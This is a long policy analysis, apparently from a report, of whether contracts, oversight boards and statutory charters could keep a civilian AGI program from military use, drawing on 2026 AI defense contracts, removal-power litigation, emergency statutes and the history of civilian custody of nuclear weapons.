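OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment and published some of the terms. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The department's own policy therefore defines much of this limit, although OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to the policies in force at signing.

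After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. They also agreed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The word "intentional" is open to dispute, since an agency could collect Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target.

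OpenAI's means of enforcement look better than Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and have cleared employees involved, so in principle it could notice and block a forbidden use. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. How well the arrangement works depends on what OpenAI's cleared staff can see on classified networks, which outsiders can't check.

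Google has not published its classified contract with the Defense Department. According to press reports in April 2026, the contract allows use for any lawful government purpose and states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If so, the contract states Google's preferences but lets the department interpret them. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February, and in May the department announced agreements with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, for lawful operational use.

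| Supplier | Wording on weapons and surveillance | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Bans both uses, even if lawful | Nobody by technical means; Anthropic could not see the use |
| OpenAI | Ties the weapons limit to law and policy; bans intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI in part, through cloud hosting and filters |
| Google, as reported | States that the models should not be used for either without proper oversight | Mainly the department |
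| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | The department and the ordinary law |

Once several suppliers had accepted "all lawful uses", the department could do without a supplier that refused, so no single company could easily insist on stricter terms. The limits set by a "lawful use" clause also change whenever the law does, and the clause adds no protection where Congress has not legislated.

### When the supplier is a government agency

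A civilian AGI agency would have more authority than Anthropic in some respects. AFPI's objection to a private company overruling elected officials would be much weaker against a government agency. Congress could also legally require the agency to limit military use. But the agency and the Defense Department would both answer to the president, who could settle a dispute between them in the department's favor.

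Civilian agencies' reaction to Trump's February order shows how fast this can happen. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from its platform for other agencies the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as independent, refused a request to use Claude on February 28. The Treasury and the State Department followed, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The agencies did not wait for a court to review the order, and Lin later ruled that every agency that had taken steps to carry it out had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

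The agency could not bring most of the claims that won Anthropic's case. A federal agency has no First Amendment right to criticize the president and no due process right to keep its work. Anthropic also won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets persons sue but excludes federal agencies from its definition of "person." Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers in giving the order. That claim is close to the one a civilian agency would most need.

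Agencies normally settle such disputes inside the executive branch. A 1979 executive order requires agencies whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to take a legal dispute to the attorney general before going to court. The attorney general also serves at the president's pleasure. An agreement between the AGI agency and the Defense Department would therefore work as instructions that the president could change, much like the Gemini agreement.

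### Terms that could survive a presidential order

A term is more likely to hold if Congress writes it into law, because the president cannot lawfully order an agency to ignore a statute. If a law barred the agency from giving any defense body a copy of its model weights, the agency and the Defense Department could not waive that rule in their agreement, and an official ordered to break it would have a legal reason to refuse. Congress would need to define forbidden uses as precisely as the ban on copies, or the attorney general could interpret the law to allow them.

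Access terms are the most promising, because even if a president orders the agency to run a military request on its own machines, the military does not get a copy of the model. The agency also keeps a record of what it did, and a law could require it to send that record to a cleared committee of Congress within a few days. This would make it harder to change the agreement secretly, though it might not prevent the military use.

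Payment terms could survive because Congress controls the money. Under the Economy Act of 1932, a federal agency that orders a service from another agency normally pays the actual cost. The AGI agency could charge the military for computing time without depending on the military for general funding. Congress could also forbid any spending on military copies of the model, just as it has barred NASA every year since 2011 from spending money on most direct cooperation with China. Such a ban can lapse if Congress leaves it out of the next budget.

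Remedies need someone outside the chain of command who can use them. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the head of the GAO sue when the executive branch withholds money that Congress has appropriated. A law on the AGI program could give the GAO a similar power to sue over forbidden transfers, although the executive might dispute the GAO's right to sue and a court could take months. For international programs, the 1988 space station rule offers a quicker remedy, since an American president cannot order a Japanese data center to accept a military job.

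The weakest terms in a government agreement would be those that depend on the agency head's judgment, such as a right to suspend service or to interpret "defensive". A president who can dismiss the agency head can usually find a replacement who will interpret the terms more favorably. Automatic suspension would be more durable. If each military permission expired after a year, Congress would have to vote to renew it, and the agency head would not have to defy anyone to let it lapse.

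## Independent oversight boards

Congress could let an oversight board, rather than an agency head, interpret a use agreement. The board would need protection from the president too, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out the usual kind of protection for agencies that exercise executive power.

### What makes a board independent

A board's independence has at least eight parts, and losing one can be enough to disable it.

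| Part | What the law has to settle | How an executive can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the members | Nominate allies, or nobody |
| Protection from removal | Whether a member can lose the job over an unwelcome finding | Dismiss the member and let the lawsuit drag on |
| Quorum | How many members must be in office before the board can act | Leave seats empty |
| Budget | Who decides what the board can spend | Propose a cut |
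| Staff | Who hires the investigators | Lend them from the agency under review |
| Access to secrets | What members may see without permission | Delay clearances |
| Power to publish | Who approves the text of a report | Edit or classify it |
| Power to block | Whether the program must stop when the board objects | Treat the objection as advice |

Eisenhower kept the Space Council weak by never giving it a full-time staff. A board that cannot act on its own findings can still do useful work, but only if somebody else acts on them.

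### A safety board for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and proposes a board of technical experts that could block the project's key decisions. Congress would give the board binding authority over these decisions, especially whether to train a new model or expand what an existing system is permitted to do. The board would also set limits on the use of AI to speed up the project's research.

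Technical teams would report to the board regularly, each time the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a predefined list. The same reports would go to executive branch officials, internal auditors and a risk monitoring team. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a surrogate argue their case anonymously. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

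This board would do little to keep the project civilian. Its members would be experts on AI risk, and the decisions reserved for them concern whether a system is safe to build or run. A separate geopolitics division would follow rival countries and prepare for military threats. A model that selected targets reliably and obeyed its operators might pass every safety review, leaving the board with no reason to refuse it.

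Congress could make the board a firewall by adding to its list of decisions any transfer of model weights to a defense body and any new service for such a body. The reporting rules would be easy to adapt, since a Defense Department request could trigger a report just as a jump in computing power does. The board would also need members who understand military operations and the laws of war.

### Two nuclear boards

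In the United States, the regulator of civilian nuclear reactors can stop work, but the safety board that oversees nuclear weapons plants can only advise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress set up in 1974, licenses civilian reactors and can fine their operators or shut the reactors down. Congress created the advisory board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988 after years of contamination and safety failures at the Energy Department's weapons sites.

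The safety board sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. If the secretary rejects one and the board repeats it, the secretary makes the final decision and must explain it to Congress. Secretaries have accepted most recommendations, partly because publicly refusing to fix a safety problem is embarrassing. This process would be less effective at preventing military use of an AI model, because the government could classify both the recommendation and the refusal.

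The safety board has had to defend its access to the sites. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting which facilities and documents the board's staff could see. Congress responded in December 2019 by writing "prompt and unfettered access" into the law, and the department revised its order the next year. An oversight board can evidently keep its right of access through a dispute with the agency it reviews if Congress is willing to restate that right.

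The safety board and the NRC each have five seats, with no more than three for one party, and both lost independence in 2025. The safety board fell below its quorum of three members, though a 2022 law softened the effect by letting it continue for up to a year without a quorum. At the NRC, President Trump required White House review of major rules in February. In May he ordered an overhaul that included deadlines for licensing decisions. In June he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, although the law allowed commissioners to be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

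The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its legal powers, including the power to shut down a reactor, but its members now had reason to fear dismissal if they displeased the president. The same change would harm a firewall board much more than it harms a regulator of private companies, because the board has to be able to refuse the president's own departments.

### The privacy board and its empty seats

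The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001, attacks argued that the government's new powers called for stronger checks. It recommended a board within the executive branch to protect civil liberties (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board within the White House in 2004, and the president could remove its members at will. In 2007 its only Democrat, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials made more than 200 changes to its first report.

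Congress rebuilt the board that year as an independent agency with five members and staggered six-year terms. The old members left in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no new ones until August 2012, so the board was legally independent but did not function for more than four years. It lacked a quorum again from January 2017 to October 2018, and for some months in 2021 and 2022.

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House personnel office emailed board members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten and asked them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the White House fired them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that the White House also fired a third Democrat, Sharon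 Bradford Franklin, who did not join LeBlanc and Felten's lawsuit. The firings left the board with one member, a Republican, and no quorum.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten on May 21. The statute does not expressly bar the president from firing members, but Walton found that its design implied such a bar. He wrote that the board would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered the board to treat both men as members.

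On July 1 a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that order during the appeal. The panel thought the government would probably win, because the president can remove officers of this rank at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. The full court declined to intervene, and in October the judges put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

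The delay affected the outcome as much as the law did. Felten's term had expired in January 2025, and Walton's order let him stay until January 29, 2026, at the latest. That date passed while the appeal was on hold. Felten's win restored him to the board for only about six weeks before the panel suspended the ruling.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which makes and enforces rules for businesses, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for cause, but six Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses part of it. The ruling overturned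 *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to protect members of independent commissions.

The Court allowed limited exceptions. An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still have protected members, and Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work. Roberts contrasted the power to sue, which is executive, with investigating and informing, which can simply support Congress. The Court did not define the boundary, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, predicted chaos as lower courts tried to find it.

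The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection in a separate case the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let the Fed governor argue her case. An AI board could not use the historical argument because it has no counterpart among the early national banks.

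The privacy board looks like a good candidate for the opening that Roberts left, because it makes no rules for the public, fines nobody and files no suits. But its members first have to show that Congress protected them from removal, a question *Slaughter* did not settle. They point out that in 2007 Congress gave them fixed terms and deleted the language about the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The Justice Department replies that Congress would not have rewritten the statute so thoroughly and left a removal limit to inference, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

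The appeal was still undecided on November 13, 2026, and *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the board. Other boards have fared badly. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which judges civil servants' appeals against dismissal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Employees of a civilian AGI program who were fired for refusing a military task would appeal to that board.

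### What protection Congress can still give

Congress now faces a choice between protecting a board's members from being fired and giving the board power to block. Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which predates *Slaughter*, gives the board binding authority over a federal program. Courts would probably treat that as executive power, so the president could fire the members at will. Members of a board that only investigates have a better chance of staying protected, especially if the board belongs to Congress.

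The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audited the NPOESS satellites, already provides independent oversight. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. Because Congress holds that removal power, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the head of the GAO could not be assigned to execute a budget law. A GAO unit with cleared inspectors could therefore examine an AGI program's logs and report on military use, but it could not stop that use.

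Congress can make it less useful for a president to fire members of a board that has blocking power. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. Suppose a five-member board must approve each transfer of model weights to a defense body, and the president's party holds three seats. If approval needs a majority of the members in office, the president can fire the other two and get unanimous approval from the remaining three. If approval needs four votes regardless of vacancies, the board can't approve any transfer after those firings until the Senate confirms a replacement.

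The effect of vacancies depends on whether the board must approve an activity before it begins. The privacy board reviews programs that are already running, so surveillance continues when it lacks a quorum. If a transfer requires a board's advance approval, it is unlawful when the board lacks the quorum to approve it. A good charter would set a high quorum for approving military use and a low one, perhaps a single member, for publishing findings.

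The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. A real military need might come up while the board is short of members. A president whose party controls the Senate could also fill the fourth seat with someone who belongs to the other party in name only.

Drafters also need to plan for a court striking down the board members' protection from removal. When the Supreme Court strikes down a removal limit, it usually leaves the agency's other powers in place. A board could then keep its authority to approve military transfers while the president could fire its members at will. The founding law could end that authority if a court strikes down the members' protection. Congress would be wise to include this from the start because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, taking powers back later may require a veto-proof majority.

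### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

The Intelligence Oversight Board, which reports to the president on possible lawbreaking by intelligence agencies, has even less protection because it depends on executive orders. According to AllGov's *President's Intelligence Advisory Board and Intelligence Oversight Board*, President George W. Bush weakened the board in 2008, and in 2009 President Barack Obama restored its duty to tell the attorney general about apparent illegal activity. A president who wanted to use a civilian AI program for military work could quickly rewrite such a board's instructions by executive order.

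Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, have a firmer basis in statute. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and fire them again.

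The offices of the dismissed inspectors general kept working under acting heads, which a board without a quorum cannot easily do. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending information about planned strikes over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee from both parties had asked for the investigation. A large permanent staff and a request from Congress evidently gave the office some protection that its dismissed chief had lacked.

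### Do boards fail when they are most needed?

The privacy board's history supports the charge that oversight boards are absent when they are needed. Its seats were empty from 2008 to 2012, while the NSA was secretly collecting the phone records of most Americans. The board did not uncover that program. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it to the press in June 2013, a month after the Senate confirmed the board's first full-time chairman.

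Once the program was public, though, the board did valuable work. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the bulk collection had no adequate legal basis and recommended ending it. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended it in 2015, partly because of the board's work and partly because of the leak and a critical court ruling. Because the board's members had read the secret files, it was hard for the program's defenders to say that critics didn't understand it.

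A second report, in July 2014, largely accepted another NSA program that collected the messages of foreigners abroad. The board's willingness to approve surveillance as well as condemn it probably made its criticism more credible.

Oversight boards have been better at explaining what happened than at preventing it. Explanations after the fact are less useful for an AGI program than for surveillance. Congress can order an agency to stop collecting phone records, but it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a model that the military has had for two years. A board that learns of a transfer to the military only afterward could still expose who approved it and recommend a tighter rule for the next model.

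### Substitutes for a board

Congressional committees have a large advantage over a board because the president cannot fire their members. They can also use the expiry of government powers as leverage. In 2026 senators let a surveillance authority lapse over concerns about Bill Pulte, whom Trump had made acting intelligence director, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026). The Senate's hearing on Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for the permanent job, then offered a way to extend it. A committee could bargain similarly over yearly permissions for military use of a civilian model.

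Congressional committees rely on the executive to tell them what is happening, and a majority from the president's party may not want to ask. They also cannot approve or reject individual transfers because of the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes. They would work best with the Government Accountability Office as their inspector.

Federal judges have life tenure, which makes them harder to remove than any board member. Since 1978, federal judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have reviewed government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Congress could require an AGI agency to get a similar court order before handling certain military requests. But the surveillance court normally hears only the government's side, and it repeatedly approved the phone records program that the privacy board later found unlawful. A court for AI would need a lawyer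 with a security clearance to argue against each request. It could also face a constitutional challenge, because approving a service for the military is less like issuing a search warrant than approving a wiretap is.

Spending conditions can make up for some of a board's weakness. Congress could forbid the AGI agency to spend money on a defense request until the board had certified it. The president could still fire the members, but the agency could not spend the money until there were enough new members to certify the request. The condition would be safer in a permanent law than in a yearly budget.

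An American president also cannot dismiss foreign partners with votes, such as the founders that would jointly control the weights in Forethought's project. These partners have access and a legal right to refuse, both of which a domestic board may lack, and they can publish their objections at home. But their votes, like Forethought's split keys, would not stop a military use that the partners supported.

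## Emergency powers that can override a charter

More than a hundred federal statutes give an American president powers in a war or an emergency that a civilian program's charter never mentions. The ones that matter most to a state AGI program let the president transfer an organization to military command, direct what companies produce, activate dormant laws or impose secrecy.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
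|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the Coast Guard to the Navy | A declaration of war that says so, or a presidential order at any time | Congress or the president | Until the president moves it back | The president |
| Move NOAA's officers, ships, equipment and stations to a military department | An emergency the president considers serious enough | The president | Until the president considers the emergency over | The president |
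| Make the Public Health Service's officer corps a military service | War, or a proclaimed emergency involving national defense | The president | The war or emergency, or part of it | The president |
| Give defense orders priority under the Defense Production Act | A finding that national defense requires it | The president, who delegates to departments | As long as the Act is in force | The president, or Congress by letting the Act expire |
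| Activate dormant statutes under the National Emergencies Act | A declared national emergency | The president | One year, renewable without limit | The president, or Congress by a resolution the president can veto |
| Keep a private invention secret | A finding that publication would harm national security | Heads of defense agencies, through the patent office | One year, renewable; longer in war or emergency | The agency that asked for secrecy, or the commerce secretary on appeal |
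| Classify government information | A finding that disclosure would harm national security | Officials with classification authority | Usually 10 to 25 years | Those officials, their superiors or an appeals panel |

Congress could also end any of these by passing a law, over a veto if necessary.

Transfers to military command can start before a war and outlast it. Franklin Roosevelt put the Coast Guard under the Navy on November 1, 1941, five weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Public Health Service's corps became a military service in 1945 and remained one until July 1952. These laws name particular services, so none would apply to a new AGI agency, but someone drafting an AGI law might copy one. The NOAA law would be the most dangerous model because it covers equipment and stations as well as people, and in an AGI program that would include the data centers.

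The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Neither power requires a declared emergency. Recent administrations have used the Act for the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and mineral production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". President Trump invoked the Act on October 22, 2026, to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened in February to use it against Anthropic.

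The Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date from September 30. The bill became law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

The Act applies most clearly to the companies around a civilian program, because its definition of "persons" does not mention federal agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use it to monopolize computing power, which would in effect ban frontier training outside a government project. She adds that experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. The same power could hurt a civilian program. If the Defense Department had first claim on a cloud company's chips, the AGI agency would lose the computing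 power it relied on, even though its charter remained in force.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency and activate powers by naming the other statutes that grant them. In 2019 Trump used one of those statutes to move $3.6 billion in military construction money to a border wall. Congress voted twice to end that emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. If an emergency required the use of the armed forces, the statute Trump used could also let the defense secretary build a data center on a military base without waiting for Congress to approve it.

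Secrecy powers also apply in peacetime. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it. Congress has passed no such rule for AI, but officials can already classify a state program's results one by one. A ban on weapons work would remain in force, but secrecy can hide a breach from the people who would object.

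### The steel seizure test

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned strike. Truman said the armed forces needed the steel, and he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. He did not follow the procedures Congress had provided for handling strikes and requisitioning property. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

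Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which divides presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden the act. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on circumstances.
3. The act conflicts with what Congress has decided. The president can win only if the Constitution gives the president this power and leaves Congress no say.

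Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. An order to build a weapon would belong there too if an AGI program's charter clearly forbade weapons work. If the charter said only that the program should serve peaceful purposes, the order might fall into the second category. If the charter let the president direct any work that national defense required, the order would fall into the first, and the ban would offer little protection. Government lawyers would therefore look for a statute that authorized what the charter forbade. Courts often prefer the more specific of two conflicting laws, but a president's lawyers could reasonably argue that an emergency law was meant to displace ordinary rules.

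The president's position would be somewhat stronger than Truman's, because Truman had seized private property and an AGI program would already belong to the government. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for them and control spending, so a president could hardly claim that Congress has no say in which agency builds weapons. In 2015 the Supreme Court let a president defy a statute in a third-category case, but that case concerned the recognition of foreign governments, a power the Court found to be the president's alone.

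The steel companies could sue because they owned the mills. A civilian agency normally could not sue, so somebody else would have to bring the case. A ruling could also come too late. The steel case took eight weeks, which was fast for the Supreme Court, and Truman returned the mills once he lost. In eight weeks, the military could easily copy and alter a model.

### The Atomic Energy Act and its delivery clause

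Civilian custody of atomic weapons was the longest American test of whether a charter could hold up against military need. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), partly declassified, covers that custody from 1945 until it ended in 1967.

A 1945 bill would have let serving military officers sit on a part-time atomic energy board and hold its two top staff jobs. Congress rejected that plan and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian commissioners and a civilian general manager. At the end of 1946, the commission took over the Manhattan Project's weapons from the Army.

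The military still had a place in the program through a Military Liaison Committee, which connected the commission with the armed services on policy. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed it, did not want "a single closed door" to the committee or to Congress. The Act also required a military officer to head the commission's division of military applications.

The most important override power was in section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The president could "from time to time" direct the commission to deliver weapons or nuclear material to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". Congress did not require a war or an emergency, limit the quantity, set an expiry date or require the president to notify anyone. The 1954 Act that replaced the 1946 law kept the clause almost unchanged, so presidents could end civilian custody without asking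 Congress to change the law.

### Truman's refusal in 1948

In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, the liaison committee's chairman, told the AEC that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons". David Lilienthal, who chaired the AEC, replied that only the president could order the transfer. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. In May 1948 General Kenneth Nichols replied for the services that the people who would use a bomb in battle must have handled and repaired it themselves, and that one military command should control it.

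A month later the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States. On July 21 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked him to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused and said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a "proper function of the civil authorities". The Act would have allowed him to approve the transfer, so civilian custody survived the crisis because of his judgment.

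The two sides then improved their plans for an emergency handover, and the services trained technicians in case Truman changed his mind. By 1950 one storage site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons on the commission's behalf. The AEC had no plan for doing this work without them, so Bradbury's technical argument for civilian custody no longer applied.

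### From the Korean War to full military custody

On June 14, 1950, eleven days before the Korean War began, Truman approved giving the military 90 bomb assemblies, without their nuclear cores, for training. After the war started, the military also stored non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The cores stayed in the United States under Atomic Energy Commission custody, ready to be flown out.

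Truman approved the first transfer of nuclear components, a small number for Guam, on April 6, 1951. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had learned of the request indirectly, and Truman had already decided by the time Dean reached the White House. According to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a 1961 White House paper, Dean considered the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the war reserve.

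In September 1952 Truman approved the general principle that the Defense Department would hold the weapons stored abroad and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". President Dwight Eisenhower applied it on a growing scale. In June 1953 he sent cores to match the parts already at sea or in places where the United States could act alone. In December 1954 he approved storing weapons at bases across the United States.

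In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that the largest nuclear weapons, those above 600 kilotons (about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb), would stay in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), even on military bases. The AEC sent civilian custodians, but commanders complained that the rules slowed them down and that a civilian's presence on a ship could reveal what it carried. In 1956 the AEC began designating the commanding officers of bomber bases and ships as its custodians, so the same officer could hold the weapons for the civilian agency and command the forces that would use them.

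In April 1956 Eisenhower also approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons still with the AEC if one of several senior military commanders declared a defense emergency. He gave up the rule for large weapons on February 26, 1959. The AEC had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy beforehand, but the committee had no vote.

The last transfer was mostly meant to save money. In 1966 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing over its remaining weapons, which were at eight military storage sites. This would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson gave the order in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the agreement in March.

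| Date | Share of the stockpile in military custody |
|---|---|
| 1947–1949 | None, except during exercises |
| Early 1953 | A few dozen of about 1,000 weapons |
| July 1955, as planned | 40% of nuclear components |
| February 1959 | About 82% |
| January 1961 | About 90% of some 18,000 weapons |
| Fiscal 1966, as authorized | About 94% |
| March 1967 | 100% |

The figures for 1953 and 1961 come from Wellerstein (2012), *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, and the others from the Department of Defense history. Wellerstein finds no single decision that ended civilian custody. He attributes its end to the growing Soviet threat, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new weapons with sealed cores that nobody could store separately. He adds that designers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

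Presidents gave up civilian custody of nuclear weapons but kept the authority to order their use, though they gave commanders some permissions in advance. In the 1960s the government began fitting the weapons with locks that needed a code. Locks would help less with AI, since anyone with a usable copy of a model can retrain it.

### A crisis under a civilian charter

Suppose Congress has created a civilian AGI agency. Its charter bars weapons work, forbids giving the armed forces a copy of any model, and has no override clause. A rival state blockades an American ally, and its hackers shut down part of the US power grid. Over two weeks the president issues nine orders.

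| Order | Legal basis | Must Congress act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Help power companies find and repair their software flaws | The charter | No |
| 2. Declare a national emergency | National Emergencies Act | No |
| 3. Make the agency's cloud contractor serve the Defense Department first | Defense Production Act | No, unless the Act has lapsed |
| 4. Classify the agency's work on software flaws | Executive order on classification | No |
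| 5. Replace the agency's head with an acting official | Removal power and the vacancies law | No, but the Senate must confirm a permanent head |
| 6. Build a military data center | Emergency construction law | No, if the emergency requires the armed forces and construction money is available |
| 7. Train a model to attack the rival's networks | None | Yes |
| 8. Give the Defense Department the model weights | None | Yes |
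| 9. Move the whole agency into the Defense Department | None | Yes |

The first six orders don't violate the charter, but after them the agency is short of computing power, much of its work is secret, and its new head owes the job to the president. The Defense Department is also preparing a place to run the model.

The seventh order is illegal as written, but the president's lawyers could rephrase it. They might ask the agency to test the rival's software to predict its next attack. A model trained for that task could also help the armed forces break in. Whether the order needed Congress would then depend on how precisely the charter defined weapons work.

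The eighth order is the most dangerous because the acting head could carry it out in hours, before anyone outside the agency knew. If the charter had copied section 6 of the 1946 Act, the president's signature alone would make the order legal. The Defense Department could then train the attack model itself, without the seventh order.

The ninth order needs a vote of Congress because presidents have had no general power to reorganize agencies since 1984. Congress might act quickly, though. Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, it gave Roosevelt broad authority to move functions between agencies. The required vote could therefore delay the transfer by only a week or two, but members of Congress would have to take responsibility for the transfer.

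### The case for an override

A charter with no lawful exception depends on Congress always being able to act in time. An attack on power or communications networks could spread in hours, while Congress was in recess or unable to meet. A president who believed the country's survival was at stake would probably act anyway. A legal override would at least limit what the president could order and leave a record of those orders.

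The armed forces made a similar argument about the bomb. The Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, a statement by an acting defense secretary, called military custody of all completed weapons necessary for readiness. A practice alert in June 1955 had supported this claim by exposing potentially serious delays in authorizing transfers and notifying the people involved. By 1967 weapons were already on missiles and bombers, and commanders had minutes instead of hours to decide.

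This is a good argument for letting the military use a civilian model quickly, but a weaker one for giving the military its own copy. Bombs had to be near the aircraft that would carry them, while a civilian agency can answer requests over a network. The best reason for a military copy is that an enemy might cut that network or destroy the agency's data centers. A charter could address much of this risk by requiring backup data centers under civilian control, although troops cut off from all of them would still have no model.

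### Drafting remedies

Congress can expressly exclude a program from the emergency laws, and the Defense Production Act already contains exclusions of this kind. Under section 104, the Act does not authorize wage or price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. Only the president or a cabinet-level official can authorize the use of priority orders to make private parties help produce chemical or biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists section 104 among the few sections that never expire.

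An AGI charter could say that emergency laws do not permit military use of the program's models. A list of those laws would probably miss some, so the charter should also say that no other law overrides it unless that law names the charter. A later Congress could ignore that rule, but courts would have a reason to read a vague emergency law narrowly.

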